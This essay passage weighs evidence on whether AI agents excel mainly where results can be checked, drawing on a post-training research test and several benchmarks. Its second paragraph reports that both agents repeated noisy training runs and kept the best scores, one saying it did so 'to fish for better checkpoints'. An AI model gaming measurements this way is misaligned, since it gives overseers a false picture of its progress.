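Owen and Bye's test of AI research provides the clearest evidence against the idea. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method for post-training a language model and asked them to invent a better one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and could run an experiment, measure the trained model's performance and try again. For comparison, they used a recent method devised by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen this method.

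GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time. The model also seemed to copy methods it already had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement.

The agents also misused the measurements. Training involves chance, so two nearly identical runs can produce different scores. Both agents repeated such runs and kept the better results. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the trained model). If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the average without any real improvement. More attempts therefore produce more false successes, as with any filter that passes bad drafts. A proof checker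 doesn't have this problem because it rejects a wrong proof every time.

Newer models had probably read about the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried it but gave up after several bad results. Neither fully solved the task, which suggests that carrying out the method was an obstacle as well as coming up with it.

In a test by Prime Intellect, an AI company, agents also had a clear measure of progress and no internet access. They similarly produced no fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked all resembled published ones. Anthropic's agents still outperformed experienced researchers' ideas for reducing deception, so models sometimes do well at research where progress can be measured. They may do best when combining known techniques is enough.

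Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers a much wider range of work, with 122 tasks such as laying out a circuit board, calculating legal fees and finding variants in a genome. Fixed programs compare each result with a hidden reference, so scoring doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Gemini 4 Carbon completes the most tasks correctly, at 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% each. With partial credit, Gemini's score rises to 77.4%, so it often gets much of a task right without finishing it correctly.

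This is weaker evidence against the idea than the research test, because the agents cannot see the references. They can check some things. For example, circuit-design software can report wires that touch when they shouldn't, but it can't show whether the board meets all the grader's requirements. Some tasks also use visual programs such as After Effects, which current agents handle poorly. The results show that agents often fail at checkable work, but Snorkel AI gives no human scores, so they don't show how far agents are behind professionals.

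### Other differences between the fields

Another advantage that could explain part of the models' success in these fields is a complete brief. The Riemann Hypothesis fits in a sentence, Bun's old code defined nearly everything about the new program, and Mercor's tasks specified what to deliver. A brief and a check often go together, because writing a test requires deciding what counts as success. But the brief also has its own effect, since GPT-5 did worse with shorter prompts in the earlier GDPval experiment. A complete brief is not enough either, since Owen and Bye's agents were told exactly what to improve.

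Models are also trained on a great deal of text about mathematics, code and medicine, while much less exists about one client's preferences or the unwritten rules of one office. The research test gives some idea of how much this matters, because all the models had the same goal and measurements. The newer models' training data probably included the human method, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher than either of the models trained without it. Astra was also more capable in general, so the training data can't explain the whole difference.

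Repeated attempts help most when each one takes little computing time and its result can be checked reliably. A failed proof uses some computing time, whereas each failed training method uses hours on expensive processors. A tax client should not receive thousands of versions of the same advice, and without a check neither she nor the agent would know which one to use. But repetition can't explain every success, because Opus 5 completed Mercor's tasks on every attempt.

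Developers have also put more effort into some fields than others. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Anthropic employees led both the Riemann proof and the Bun port, with far more computing power and knowledge of the models than most customers have. This effort results partly from the ability to check results, since developers can train with checkable rewards only where a test exists. But that ability alone cannot explain when models caught up. Forecasts could be checked against events just as clearly when professionals led by 20 points, and the best models scored below Mercor's accountants only eighteen months before Opus 5 scored 100%.

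The strength of the human competition also varies. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the competition was every mathematician who had attempted it since 1859. The Bun port had no human competitor, only Sumner's estimate of how long engineers would take. Microsoft's physicians worked alone on cases outside their usual practice, and Mercor chose junior accountants for tasks on which it expected even mid-level accountants to score 55%. Metaculus's bots tied with a team of professionals doing their normal work.
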